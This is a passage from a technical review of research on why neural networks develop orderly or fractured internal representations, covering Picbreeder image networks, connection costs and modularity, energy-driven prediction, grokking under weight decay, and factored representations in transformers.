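Suppose a network must say which side of a line a hidden point lies on. It needs only one number, the point's distance from that line. A second task with a line at a different angle requires another number, and together the two numbers fix the point's position. Tasks with other lines require no new information, because the network can work out every answer from that position.

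*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) measured how reusable such variables are in recurrent networks. The researchers trained a linear decoder to read the hidden variables in some parts of their range and tested it on the rest. With enough tasks, the median r² on the untrained parts was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder trained on the whole range. Both figures rose with the number of tasks, and the gap between them shrank. The decoder generalised best when the directions for different variables were nearly perpendicular, so that a change in one variable barely affected the reading of another.

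Every task in these experiments contributed to the loss, so the networks stored the variables because doing so reduced it. This doesn't by itself explain why they kept the variables separate, which may depend on the architecture and the learning process. The result also requires that the tasks together depend on all of the variables. In the example with lines, a thousand tasks with parallel lines would still require only one number. The variety of the tasks therefore matters more than their number, as it did in the proofs about agents with many goals. The orbit and Othello networks that transferred badly had each trained on a single prediction task. Training similar networks on many tasks and then repeating Vafa and colleagues' experiments would test this explanation directly.

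## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

Networks trained on different tasks naturally develop different internal states, so comparing networks that give the same output for every input is a better way to test how far performance determines structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks of this kind that each draw a single picture.

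### Looking inside a network that draws

Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution. Colouring each pixel by a hidden unit's activity there gives a similar picture of what that unit computes. For example, a unit that computes a bell curve of x appears as a symmetrical vertical band down the middle.

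The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and other people could breed from those. The networks started small, and the site's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, added units and connections as well as changing weights.

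Kumar and colleagues chose three of these pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and used gradient descent to train new networks to reproduce them. When they kept the skull network's original, irregular wiring and started from random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore converted each evolved network into ordinary layers that perform the same computation, randomized the weights and trained the network for 100,000 steps. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

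The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers. Some units trace the overall shape of the skull, while others correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides don't seem to match until the output. The 12 layers before it contain irregular patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull.

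The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the trained skull network distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. The researchers published the examples they thought showed each network at its best, but they also released the results for every weight.

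Kumar and colleagues call the organisation of the trained copies a fractured entangled representation (FER). "Fractured" means that a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, as when a network computes the two sides of a skull separately. "Entangled" means that unrelated concepts are mixed together. In the trained apple network, for instance, changing one weight often altered the stem, body and colour together. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and independent concepts stay separate.

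These networks have no environment to track, because each output depends only on the current pixel. They therefore provide evidence about how information is organised, but little about whether a system will represent its environment at all.

### Why the evolved networks were more orderly

Picbreeder's visitors saw only pictures, and the loss in gradient descent measured only errors in the picture. Neither process evaluated the hidden units, so the difference in internal structure must have come from the path of the search, the way the networks grew, or the changing goals.

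The path each search took clearly affected the network's internal structure. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of the search, well before they looked like a face, and a face appeared before the skull did. Later mutations built on a symmetric base, because a new unit whose inputs are all symmetric produces a symmetric output. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished skull. It could correct an error on the left without changing the right, and nothing in the loss favored correcting both sides together.

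Growth could help because a small network has few units and must reuse them, but Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that casts doubt on this as a full explanation. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce existing Picbreeder images, without people choosing the parents. These networks grew in the same way but ended up with more units and connections than the originals. The extra size doesn't prove that the networks were fractured, but it suggests that growth alone was not enough to produce the tidier networks.

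The remaining possible explanation is the changing goals. Most Picbreeder visitors had no fixed target, so someone whose egg started to resemble a teapot could decide to breed teapots. Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular when the goals they were selected for kept changing, but Picbreeder may also have favoured order in another way. Visitors chose among the mutated offspring of earlier choices. A network's line was likely to end if its offspring all looked like noise, but could continue if they were varied and still recognisable. Choosing by appearance alone could therefore favour networks that were easy to change.

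This is Arnold and colleagues' answer to the black-box objection, applied to mutation instead of learning. It seems the most convincing explanation of the difference, and it means that the orderly structure did benefit the network's descendants, though the loss used to train the copies didn't include that benefit.

People's taste may also have contributed, since people tend to find symmetry attractive. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder, replacing the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting collections were generally less varied than the human one, and their pictures were less sharp and refined. The AI models moved in smaller steps than people did and kept returning to the same pictures. The choosers' habits affect where such a search goes, but differences between the pictures don't show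 whether the networks behind them are more or less orderly.

### Depth, wiring and smoothness

The evolved wiring seems to explain part of the difference. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept that wiring, randomised the other weights and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of the hidden units became symmetric, although the network was less orderly than the original.

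The researchers also tried to recover orderly networks without knowing the evolved wiring. Their method trains a dense network, removes units whose activity closely resembles that of another unit in the same layer, and then trains the remaining network further. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight in turn and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the intended object. At best, the object remained recognizable for 18% of the weights in the skull network, 28% in the butterfly network and 24% in the apple network. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero with the same number of weights left, so which connections remain matters more than how many.

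The score also depended on the network's depth. When Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers, it peaked at a particular depth for each picture. However, the score measures robustness more directly than organisation, because a weight that neatly opens the mouth counts the same as one that barely affects the picture.

Do and colleagues argue that orderly solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions as networks get wider. For a picture with P basic parts, drawn by a network with L layers of W units, they put the share at no more than

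W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

With three parts and three layers, the limit is 0.07% for layers of 10 units and 0.01% for layers of 20. With two layers, the same formula gives 72% and 86%, so the limit rises with width instead of falling. The argument therefore works only for deeper networks, and even there it applies to solutions picked at random, which is not how training finds them.

A simpler measure is the smoothness of the hidden units' pictures. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that uses total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is higher for fine, irregular patterns than for smooth ones. But a smooth picture can still mix two concepts, so this measure is better at detecting disorder than at confirming that a representation is factored.

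Sheppard and colleagues obtained much more regular units from gradient descent by adding a penalty to the loss, so an open-ended search isn't the only way to get them. They also found a few fairly symmetric units in an ordinary gradient-trained butterfly network, though the contrast with the evolved networks is still large.

### How far the finding extends

Three pictures are a small sample, but there is other evidence that Picbreeder networks are orderly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, which found that factored representations were common on the site. A more serious problem is that orderly evolved networks produced the target pictures, so each picture was certain to have a compact, orderly solution. An arbitrary photograph might have no such solution, in which case a disorderly network would not be surprising.

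The unusual activation functions are less of a concern. Picbreeder's units could compute sines and bell curves, which make repetition and symmetry easy to produce, but so could the trained copies. Copies that used only ReLUs, the standard units that keep positive values and turn negative ones into zero, were also fractured.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the disorder appeared only because they were looking at single units. Researchers had at first missed the Othello network's simple code for the board because they used linear probes to look for the wrong distinction. Kumar and colleagues therefore viewed the activity along its main directions of variation, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained networks still looked disorderly, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. These checks don't cover every possible change of coordinates, but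 they make a hidden orderly code in the trained networks unlikely.

Training on a single picture may be the most important limitation. A network trained on every pixel of one skull has no unseen data to generalise to, so training doesn't favour learning that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that training one network on thousands of skulls might lead it to represent symmetry once and reuse it, but they didn't run this experiment.

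Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. Given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums, but it might have had a single procedure that the question about animals didn't trigger. GPT-4 answers both correctly, but we can't tell from its answers whether it has one procedure for addition or several good ones.

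Evidence from more recent models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite research that found simple, regular patterns in language models' internal activity for counting, colours and days of the week. They also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and rarely covered ones in fragments. Researchers could test this by looking for the same concept, such as addition, in common and uncommon contexts within one model.

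### When the same function allows almost any representation

The picture networks are examples of what can happen. Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom the output leaves in a network simple enough to solve. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so its output is

y = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and the hidden activity is W₁x. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible table Q, and W₂ by its inverse, rearranges the hidden activity without affecting the output:

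(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

This let them arrange the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. They then asked whether anything besides the training score would favour a hidden arrangement that reflects the task.

Generalisation doesn't. Performance on new cases also depends only on the product, so the networks that generalise best can have almost any hidden arrangement. Robustness to noise in the input doesn't help either, for the same reason. If each input number has added noise of variance σ², the expected loss rises by

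(σ²/2) × ‖W₂W₁‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries.

Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. The smallest possible case has one weight in each layer. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct output is 6, so that w₁ × w₂ = 6. The weights could both be √6, or about 2.45, or they could be 1 and 6. Now add independent noise e₁ and e₂, each with mean zero and variance s², to the two weights. The output changes by

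(w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂) − 6 = w₁e₂ + w₂e₁ + e₁e₂

When the noise is small, the last term is negligible and the variance of the output is about (w₁² + w₂²)s². For equal weights this is (6 + 6)s² = 12s². For weights of 1 and 6 it is (1 + 36)s² = 37s², about three times as much. Equal weights give the smallest variance, because w₁² + w₂² is always at least 2w₁w₂, which is 12. Noise in the input has the same effect on both networks, since both multiply it by 6.

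Braun and colleagues proved that, in larger networks, the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same table of similarities between their responses to different inputs. The training data determine this table completely. For example, if the task places items in a hierarchy, items close together in it have similar hidden activity.

However, this doesn't determine what each unit stands for. Even with one weight per layer, weights of −√6 and −√6 are as robust as the positive pair, although the hidden activity has the opposite sign. With more units, any rotation of the hidden activity is equally robust. Suppose a network must pass on two independent numbers, a and b, each with mean zero and variance 1. These are three ways to store them in two units:

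| First unit | Second unit | Output error from small weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 8s² |
| (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 | 8s² |
| a | a + b | 12s² |

The error is the expected squared error, summed over both outputs. Weight noise disfavors the third arrangement but not the second, which mixes a and b in both units. Robustness to weight noise can therefore explain why two systems have similar tables of similarities, but not why each feature would have its own unit.

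Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered the hidden units' responses to 1,024 images so that they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. They also made changes that preserve a network's outputs exactly, such as duplicating units or adding units with no outgoing connections. Adding noise to the weights generally harmed the altered networks more than the original, although those with duplicated units were less affected because the noise partly averaged out.

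Training often produces representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues think a preference for robust solutions or small weights may explain this, but they describe such a preference as an inductive bias (a tendency to reach some solutions before others that score equally well), not a general principle.

It is tempting to treat mutation as a kind of weight noise. If mutations keep disturbing the weights, networks that tolerate them should leave more working offspring, and evolution might then favour the more robust arrangements. This is an inference, since Braun and colleagues didn't study evolving populations, and it depends on how mutations work. Suppose that mutations change each weight by a percentage of its size instead of by a fixed amount. The noise in a weight w then has variance s²w², and the output variance for the pair is

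w₁² × s²w₂² + w₂² × s²w₁² = 72s²

Equal weights and weights of 1 and 6 give the same result, so this kind of mutation gives no reason to prefer either. Tolerating mutations would also not have been enough for a Picbreeder network, because its offspring had to look different enough to interest a visitor.

### How finer tasks narrow the options

A more demanding task gives a network less freedom in what information it keeps. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two internal states functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the answer. One way to test this is stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained translator. The test has to work in both directions, because a state with more information can always replace one with less.

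Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. If two states contain the same information about a dog's breed, they also contain the same information about whether it is a terrier, because the breed determines whether it is one. The reverse doesn't hold, since two states could both indicate whether a dog is a terrier while only one indicates its breed. The finest task is to reconstruct the input. States that match on that task are representationally similar by their definition, and they match on every task whose answer the input determines.

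This kind of representational similarity depends on what information a state contains, while Braun and colleagues' kind depends on how that information is arranged. For example, storing a and b gives the same information as storing a and a + b, but in a different arrangement. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define similarity relative to what the rest of the network can do with a state. The two arrangements are equivalent if the rest of the network can apply any linear transformation, but not if it can only rotate the activity. Finer tasks limit what a network can discard, but they don't by themselves determine how it arranges the information it keeps.

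A network can succeed at its own task and be of little use for the next one. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, consider a network that will later face a particular set of tasks. It needs to distinguish two inputs only if at least one of those tasks requires different answers for them, so adding tasks to the set can require more distinctions but never fewer. If a network trained to tell circles from squares represents red and blue circles identically, nothing that reads only its internal state can later recover the colour.

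They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, by comparing nine pairs of networks whose scores on the original task differed by only 0.0036 on average. They then froze each network and trained a new output stage on later tasks with few examples. On these tasks, one network in each pair scored 0.1718 higher on average. On simpler images of coloured shapes, all 15 networks had perfect scores on the original task, so those scores couldn't be used to predict which network would be most useful later.

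The more reusable networks kept the extra information because Meng and colleagues had added a term to the loss that rewarded preserving distinctions the later tasks were expected to need. This supports the idea that networks represent what their training makes useful, since training here rewarded preserving those distinctions as well as success on the original task. The advantage was largest when later training data were scarce. In a test on compatible new tasks, preserving the distinctions improved scores by 0.1715 with few examples but by only 0.0241 with the full data, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

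Performance can suffer when the format of internal information varies between inputs, even if no information is lost. Meng and colleagues applied reversible changes of coordinates to the internal states, using different changes for different inputs. The score on later tasks fell from 0.4096 to 0.0154, and it returned to 0.4096 when they undid the changes. A fractured representation could cause a milder form of the same problem. If a network encodes one concept differently in different contexts, a rule learned in one context may not work in another. But the researchers imposed the inconsistency, so the experiment doesn't measure how often training produces it.

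## The effect of costs on wiring, energy and weight size

If two networks have identical outputs, the task score can't favour one over the other, but a cost on their internal workings can. Experimenters usually add such a cost to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × cost

The cost might be the number of connections, the energy the network uses or the size of its weights, and λ sets how much the cost counts toward the total. If two networks have the same task loss, the one with the lower cost has the lower total for any positive λ.

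A larger λ also changes how well the network does its task. In the earlier example of two weights whose product should be 6, let the cost be the sum of their squares, as in weight decay. Like robustness to weight noise, this cost favours equal weights. If the task loss is the squared error, the total is lowest when the product is 6 − λ, because making the weights slightly smaller lowers the weighted cost by more than it raises the error. When λ is 0.01, the output is 5.99. When λ is 6 or more, both weights are zero in the best network, so it always outputs zero.

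Different costs favour different structures. These are the three ways of passing on two numbers, a and b, that gave different results under weight noise:

| First unit | Second unit | Sum of squared weights | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 4 | 4 |
| (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 | 4 | 8 |
| a | a + b | 6 | 6 |

A penalty on the number of connections can explain why each number would have its own unit, but weight decay can't, because it doesn't favour the first arrangement over the second.

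A cost on wiring, energy or weight size is part of measured performance, because selection or training acts on it. A structure that lowers the cost therefore has a benefit even if it doesn't help with the task.

### Evolving networks with a cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether a cost on connections makes networks modular. They used Kashtan and Alon's retina task, but with the fixed goal of detecting target patterns on both sides. In 50 runs they selected networks for accuracy alone. In another 50 they also selected for low connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared connection lengths. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 25,000 generations.

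They included the cost in a random 25% of the comparisons between networks, instead of adding it to the score with a weight λ. In those comparisons, a network beat another only if it was at least as good on both accuracy and cost, and better on at least one. The other comparisons used accuracy alone.

To measure modularity, the researchers divided each network into the modules that gave the highest value of Q. Q is the share of connections within modules, minus the share expected if the same number of connections were placed at random. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost, but never without it.

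The cost also raised the median network's accuracy from 98% to 100%, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have fewer weights for evolution to adjust.

Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of modularity and cost. They found perfect networks across the whole range, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not have the same effect as the cost.

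The researchers tested how well the networks adapted by moving perfect networks to a task where a pattern on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it. When the tasks were switched in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The cost still applied after the switch, so some of the difference may come from continued selection for low connection cost rather than from the modules.

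These networks became easy to change without the selection for learning that Arnold and colleagues emphasise. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost might create the first modules, which selection for adaptability could then develop further. They also found that changing goals increased modularity, a result the AI Safety Camp team mostly failed to reproduce. Networks with a connection cost and a fixed goal were about as modular as the best results from changing goals, and networks with both a connection cost and changing goals were the most modular.

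A similar cost can produce hierarchy, in which modules feed into other modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks with a connection cost became hierarchical, while those without one didn't, even on hierarchical tasks. Hierarchy helped the networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

However, modules that evolve because of a cost don't necessarily correspond to parts of the task. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, the cost also increased modularity, though to a lesser extent, on a task that required combining information from all eight of the retina's pixels.

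### Modular wiring without specialised modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, directly tested whether modular wiring leads to specialised functions. They built networks from two modules of 25 units and gave each module an image of a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, each module had to recognise its own digit but needed only one bit of information about the other digit, whether it was odd or even.

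The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

so Q is 0.5 when the modules are unconnected and about 0.41 when p is 0.1. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation increased sharply only as Q approached its maximum. A tenth of the possible connections is about 62, easily enough to carry more than the one bit that the task required.

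The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then helped to identify the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if neither was large enough to recognise both. A limit on size can therefore make specialisation useful, but modular wiring doesn't show that the modules have specialised.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, reached a similar conclusion with networks that classify photographs. An existing penalty that gathers weights into groups reduced accuracy and didn't give the groups meaningful roles. They instead made the groups compete, so that only the group with the strongest response to a photograph remains active. They added two terms to the loss, one that rewards a clear winner for each photograph and another that rewards using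 all the groups equally across photographs.

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Photographs from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, activated the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The extra terms included no categories, but they rewarded using different groups for different photographs. The division into groups was therefore part of measured performance, and only the assignment of photographs to groups emerged from the task.

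Specialised functions can also arise without modular wiring. Liu, Khona and colleagues note that recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts can develop groups of units with similar functions, even though the units in a group aren't especially strongly connected to each other.

### Distance in the brain

Long connections take more material and energy than short ones, so the positions of brain regions may influence how the brain is organised. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100 units, with each unit matched to a region in the left half of the human brain. The networks had to remember a stimulus and respond when it reappeared.

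Networks without spatial constraints reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74% when inputs could enter only through visual regions and outputs could leave only through certain other regions. Adding a penalty that favoured weaker connections between more distant regions raised the restricted networks' accuracy to 76% and nearly halved the training they needed for performance to level off, but the networks without spatial constraints still learned faster.

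Only the networks with the distance penalty predicted human brain activity better than chance. The activity was recorded while people did a different memory task. Some of the networks' resemblance to brain activity came from the penalty, because it included the measured distances between brain regions. Networks with rearranged positions that preserved the smoothness of the layout also predicted the activity better than chance, though by less.

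The task also affected the wiring. Early in training, the networks' wiring matched the distances most closely, but the networks couldn't yet do the task or predict brain activity better than chance. As they learned, their wiring matched the distances less closely, and they developed long-range connections and highly connected hubs.

### Saving energy by predicting

A cost on energy can produce predictions even when a network has no other task. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed networks sequences of handwritten digits in numerical order. Each of 784 units received the brightness of one pixel, and the network couldn't reduce this input. The researchers trained the connections between the units to minimise the average of

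|x + r|

where x is a unit's input from the image and r is its total input from other units. This sum stands for the energy used in sending and receiving signals. It is zero when r = −x, so the network saves energy by cancelling each pixel's input as it arrives. To do this accurately, it has to predict the next digit.

The trained networks learned to cancel the next digit, and their predictions improved as each sequence progressed. About 17 units appeared to carry these predictions. When Ali and colleagues disabled them, the network could still make a crude prediction but no longer improved it as the sequence progressed.

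This is weaker evidence for unrewarded prediction than it first appears. As Ali and colleagues point out, reversing the sign of r turns the energy cost into an ordinary prediction error. The loss therefore rewarded prediction directly, even though it was described as an energy cost. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) extended the approach to units that send brief pulses, as real neurons do.

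In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) found a representation that the same kind of cost did not directly specify. Their network received a series of glimpses of a photograph, like those a person gets by moving their eyes. Before each new glimpse, it received the direction and distance of the next movement, but never its position in the photograph. Every series began at the centre, so the network could work out its position by adding up the movements.

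The network learned to do this. Linear probes recovered its horizontal and vertical position with R² values of 0.91 and 0.93. When the researchers disabled the 22 units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to the probes, energy use rose significantly and the network began cancelling the current glimpse instead of the next one. Disabling 22 random units had no notable effect. The network's record of its position therefore meets the usual standard for a representation.

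The first network was trained only to reduce its energy use, and a record of position helped it do so. Networks with the same basic design did not develop this record when Nortmann and colleagues trained them to identify objects or to give similar responses to glimpses of the same scene. Such a comparison is needed to link a representation to a particular benefit.

But prediction can emerge without an energy cost. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained recurrent networks to identify the notes in noisy versions of Bach's music. They then froze the networks and trained a simple readout to predict the next set of notes from the networks' internal activity. At moderate noise levels, the readout predicted better than a simple model given the noise-free current notes, but at low noise levels it did not.

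This is probably because knowing what usually comes next helps to identify notes that are hard to hear, but is unnecessary when they are clear. The networks' advantage over a model without memory also became substantial at about the noise level where the predictive information appeared. Prediction thus seems to have arisen because it helped with the task itself. But Gupta and Tabas didn't alter the predictive information to check whether the networks used it.

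### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits all its training data early but doesn't generalise until much later, a delay called grokking. In one example, Sheppard and colleagues used weight decay to train a small transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In this system, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97.

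The network answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. For tens of thousands of steps after that, it got almost none of the other problems right. Then its accuracy on them rose quickly, passing 99% after about 79,000 steps. This run followed the typical pattern but was somewhat faster than the median of eight runs, which was 98,000 steps.

The internal change was much less sudden. Sheppard and colleagues plotted each hidden unit's activity for every pair of numbers. Faint, regular patterns were visible well before the network could solve new problems, and they gradually became clearer. They cite a 2023 analysis led by Neel Nanda that found the same gradual development in a network learning addition.

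For addition, the regular patterns are waves. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that three kinds of network all ended up using a small number of wave frequencies. Waves suit this task because the numbers from 0 to 96 can be placed around a circle, with the number a at an angle of A = 2πa/97. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 96 automatically returns to the start. The network can calculate the result from waves for the separate numbers, using the identity

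cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

If accuracy were the only thing that mattered, this development would be puzzling, because training accuracy was already almost perfect and accuracy on new problems had yet to improve. But weight decay keeps changing the network after it has fitted the training data. In a simple model with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example. The training error then doesn't depend on w₂, but the error on new cases may. If the correct value of w₂ is 0 and it starts at 2, only weight decay can correct it, by multiplying it at each step by

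1 − αλ

where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.03, w₂ takes about 23,000 steps to halve. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) works out this slow process exactly for linear models and reports that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling.

The example also shows why weight decay doesn't always help. If the correct value of w₂ were 2, shrinking it would make the model worse on new cases. A common explanation of grokking is that in modular arithmetic, a regular solution needs smaller weights than memorising each answer. Weight decay also removes unused structures, much as mutation does in animals.

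Too little weight decay can leave a network with only memorised answers, while too much can destroy what it has learned. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. One run with a weight decay of about 0.00003 only memorised the training problems, one with 0.00012 generalised, and one with 0.0012 fitted the training problems and then forgot them, though these runs also differed in learning rate. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* likewise found that weight decay was the most important influence and worked only within a middle range. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the wave patterns.

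### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking, however. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised late without it, even though their weights grew throughout training. This contradicts the view that networks generalise only after weight decay removes the memorised answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also reports delayed generalisation without weight decay in a mathematical model, although regularisation affected whether the model could reach a given level of performance.

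Without weight decay, all eight of Sheppard and colleagues' networks still learned division modulo 97, but they took a median of 1,255,000 steps, about 13 times as long as with it.

Something other than a cost on the weights must therefore be able to produce the general solution. One possibility is the task loss. After every training answer is correct, the loss can keep falling as the network gives those answers higher probabilities, so measured performance can still improve while accuracy stays flat.

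### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues designed a penalty that acts on a network's activity instead of its weights. A second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network's loss becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Symmetrical or repetitive activity is easier to reconstruct from a few numbers, so the main network benefits from becoming more regular. The researchers rescale its activity before compression, because otherwise the network could reduce the reconstruction error by making all its activity smaller.

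The two networks take turns learning. The main network changes its weights while the second stays fixed, and then the second learns to reconstruct the activity better. But it learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, which in some experiments is as little as 10%. If it learned from everything, it might adapt to the irregular activity, and the penalty would put less pressure on the main network to change. The penalty starts at zero and increases gradually so that it doesn't stop the main network from learning its task.

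They first tried this on the Picbreeder butterfly, where ordinary gradient descent tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. One version compressed each hidden unit's activity across the whole picture to two numbers. It produced many regular units, but a lot were redundant. Another version compressed a whole layer's activity at each pixel to four numbers, and many units showed the butterfly's main shape.

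The results varied with the starting weights. Both networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the network without the penalty, so the extra regularity did not improve the picture. A layer can be easy to compress without keeping separate concepts apart, for example if it is full of copies of one pattern.

The penalty made networks generalise much faster on division modulo 97. The table shows the median number of steps a network took to solve at least 99% of new problems, with the number of successful runs out of eight in brackets. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier part of its input.

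| What the penalty acted on | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Individual attention weights across problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention weights for each problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| Individual hidden units across problems | 48,000 (7) | No median (1) |
| A layer's hidden units for each problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

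Measured in training steps, the fastest version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone and 114 times as fast as training with neither. Each step takes more computation, though, because it involves running and training a second network. The researchers tuned the penalty for each version by trial and error but kept weight decay at 0.03, so a different amount of weight decay might have narrowed the 12-fold gap.

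The second network has some effect even without learning. When it kept its random starting weights, the version that acted on a layer's attention weights generalised in 33,000 steps, about three times as fast as weight decay alone. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from limiting how varied the activity can be. But what the second network learned from also mattered, because the version that learned selectively needed only 13,000 steps, compared with 41,000 when it learned from all the activity.

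The penalty made the networks generalise sooner but did not raise their eventual accuracy, since the networks without it also passed 99%. All the new problems came from the same kind of division as the training problems. Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether the more regular networks could, like Clune and colleagues' modular networks, switch to a different task more quickly.

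## Structure produced by the architecture and the learning process

A network sometimes develops an orderly representation even though a messier one would score equally well and training did not penalize its weights, wiring or activity. The order must then come from an inductive bias of the architecture or the learning process. Such biases are the most direct challenge to the idea that internal structure appears only when it improves performance.

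### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, looked for such a bias in networks that predict the next item in a sequence. They ran five processes side by side, each with its own hidden state. At every step, three processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They merged the five symbols into a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only an arbitrary number for each token, with no sign that it combined five symbols.

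To predict as well as possible, the network must track what the past reveals about all five hidden states. A joint representation would cover every combination of states. Each process has three dimensions, like a list of three probabilities, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, it would need 242 independent numbers. A factored representation tracks each process separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. When the processes are independent, the factored representation loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

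Shai and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. By this measure, an ideal factored representation needs 10 directions and an ideal joint one needs 135. The network started at about 100 and settled at 11. It had only 120 dimensions available, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions also factored. None of them had weight decay. The directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular to one another. They added up to 14 dimensions when counted one process at a time, compared with 12 when counted together.

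Both kinds of representation allow perfect prediction here, so the loss can't explain why the network learned the factored one. Information about the state of each process is useful because it helps to predict the next token, but this doesn't explain why the network represents the processes separately. Arnold and colleagues attribute this separation to selection for learning. They could argue that revising a belief after each token counts as learning under their broad definition, and that separate beliefs are easier to revise. But a correctly revised joint representation would have the same loss, so ease of revision could matter only by making the factored solution easier for gradient descent to find.

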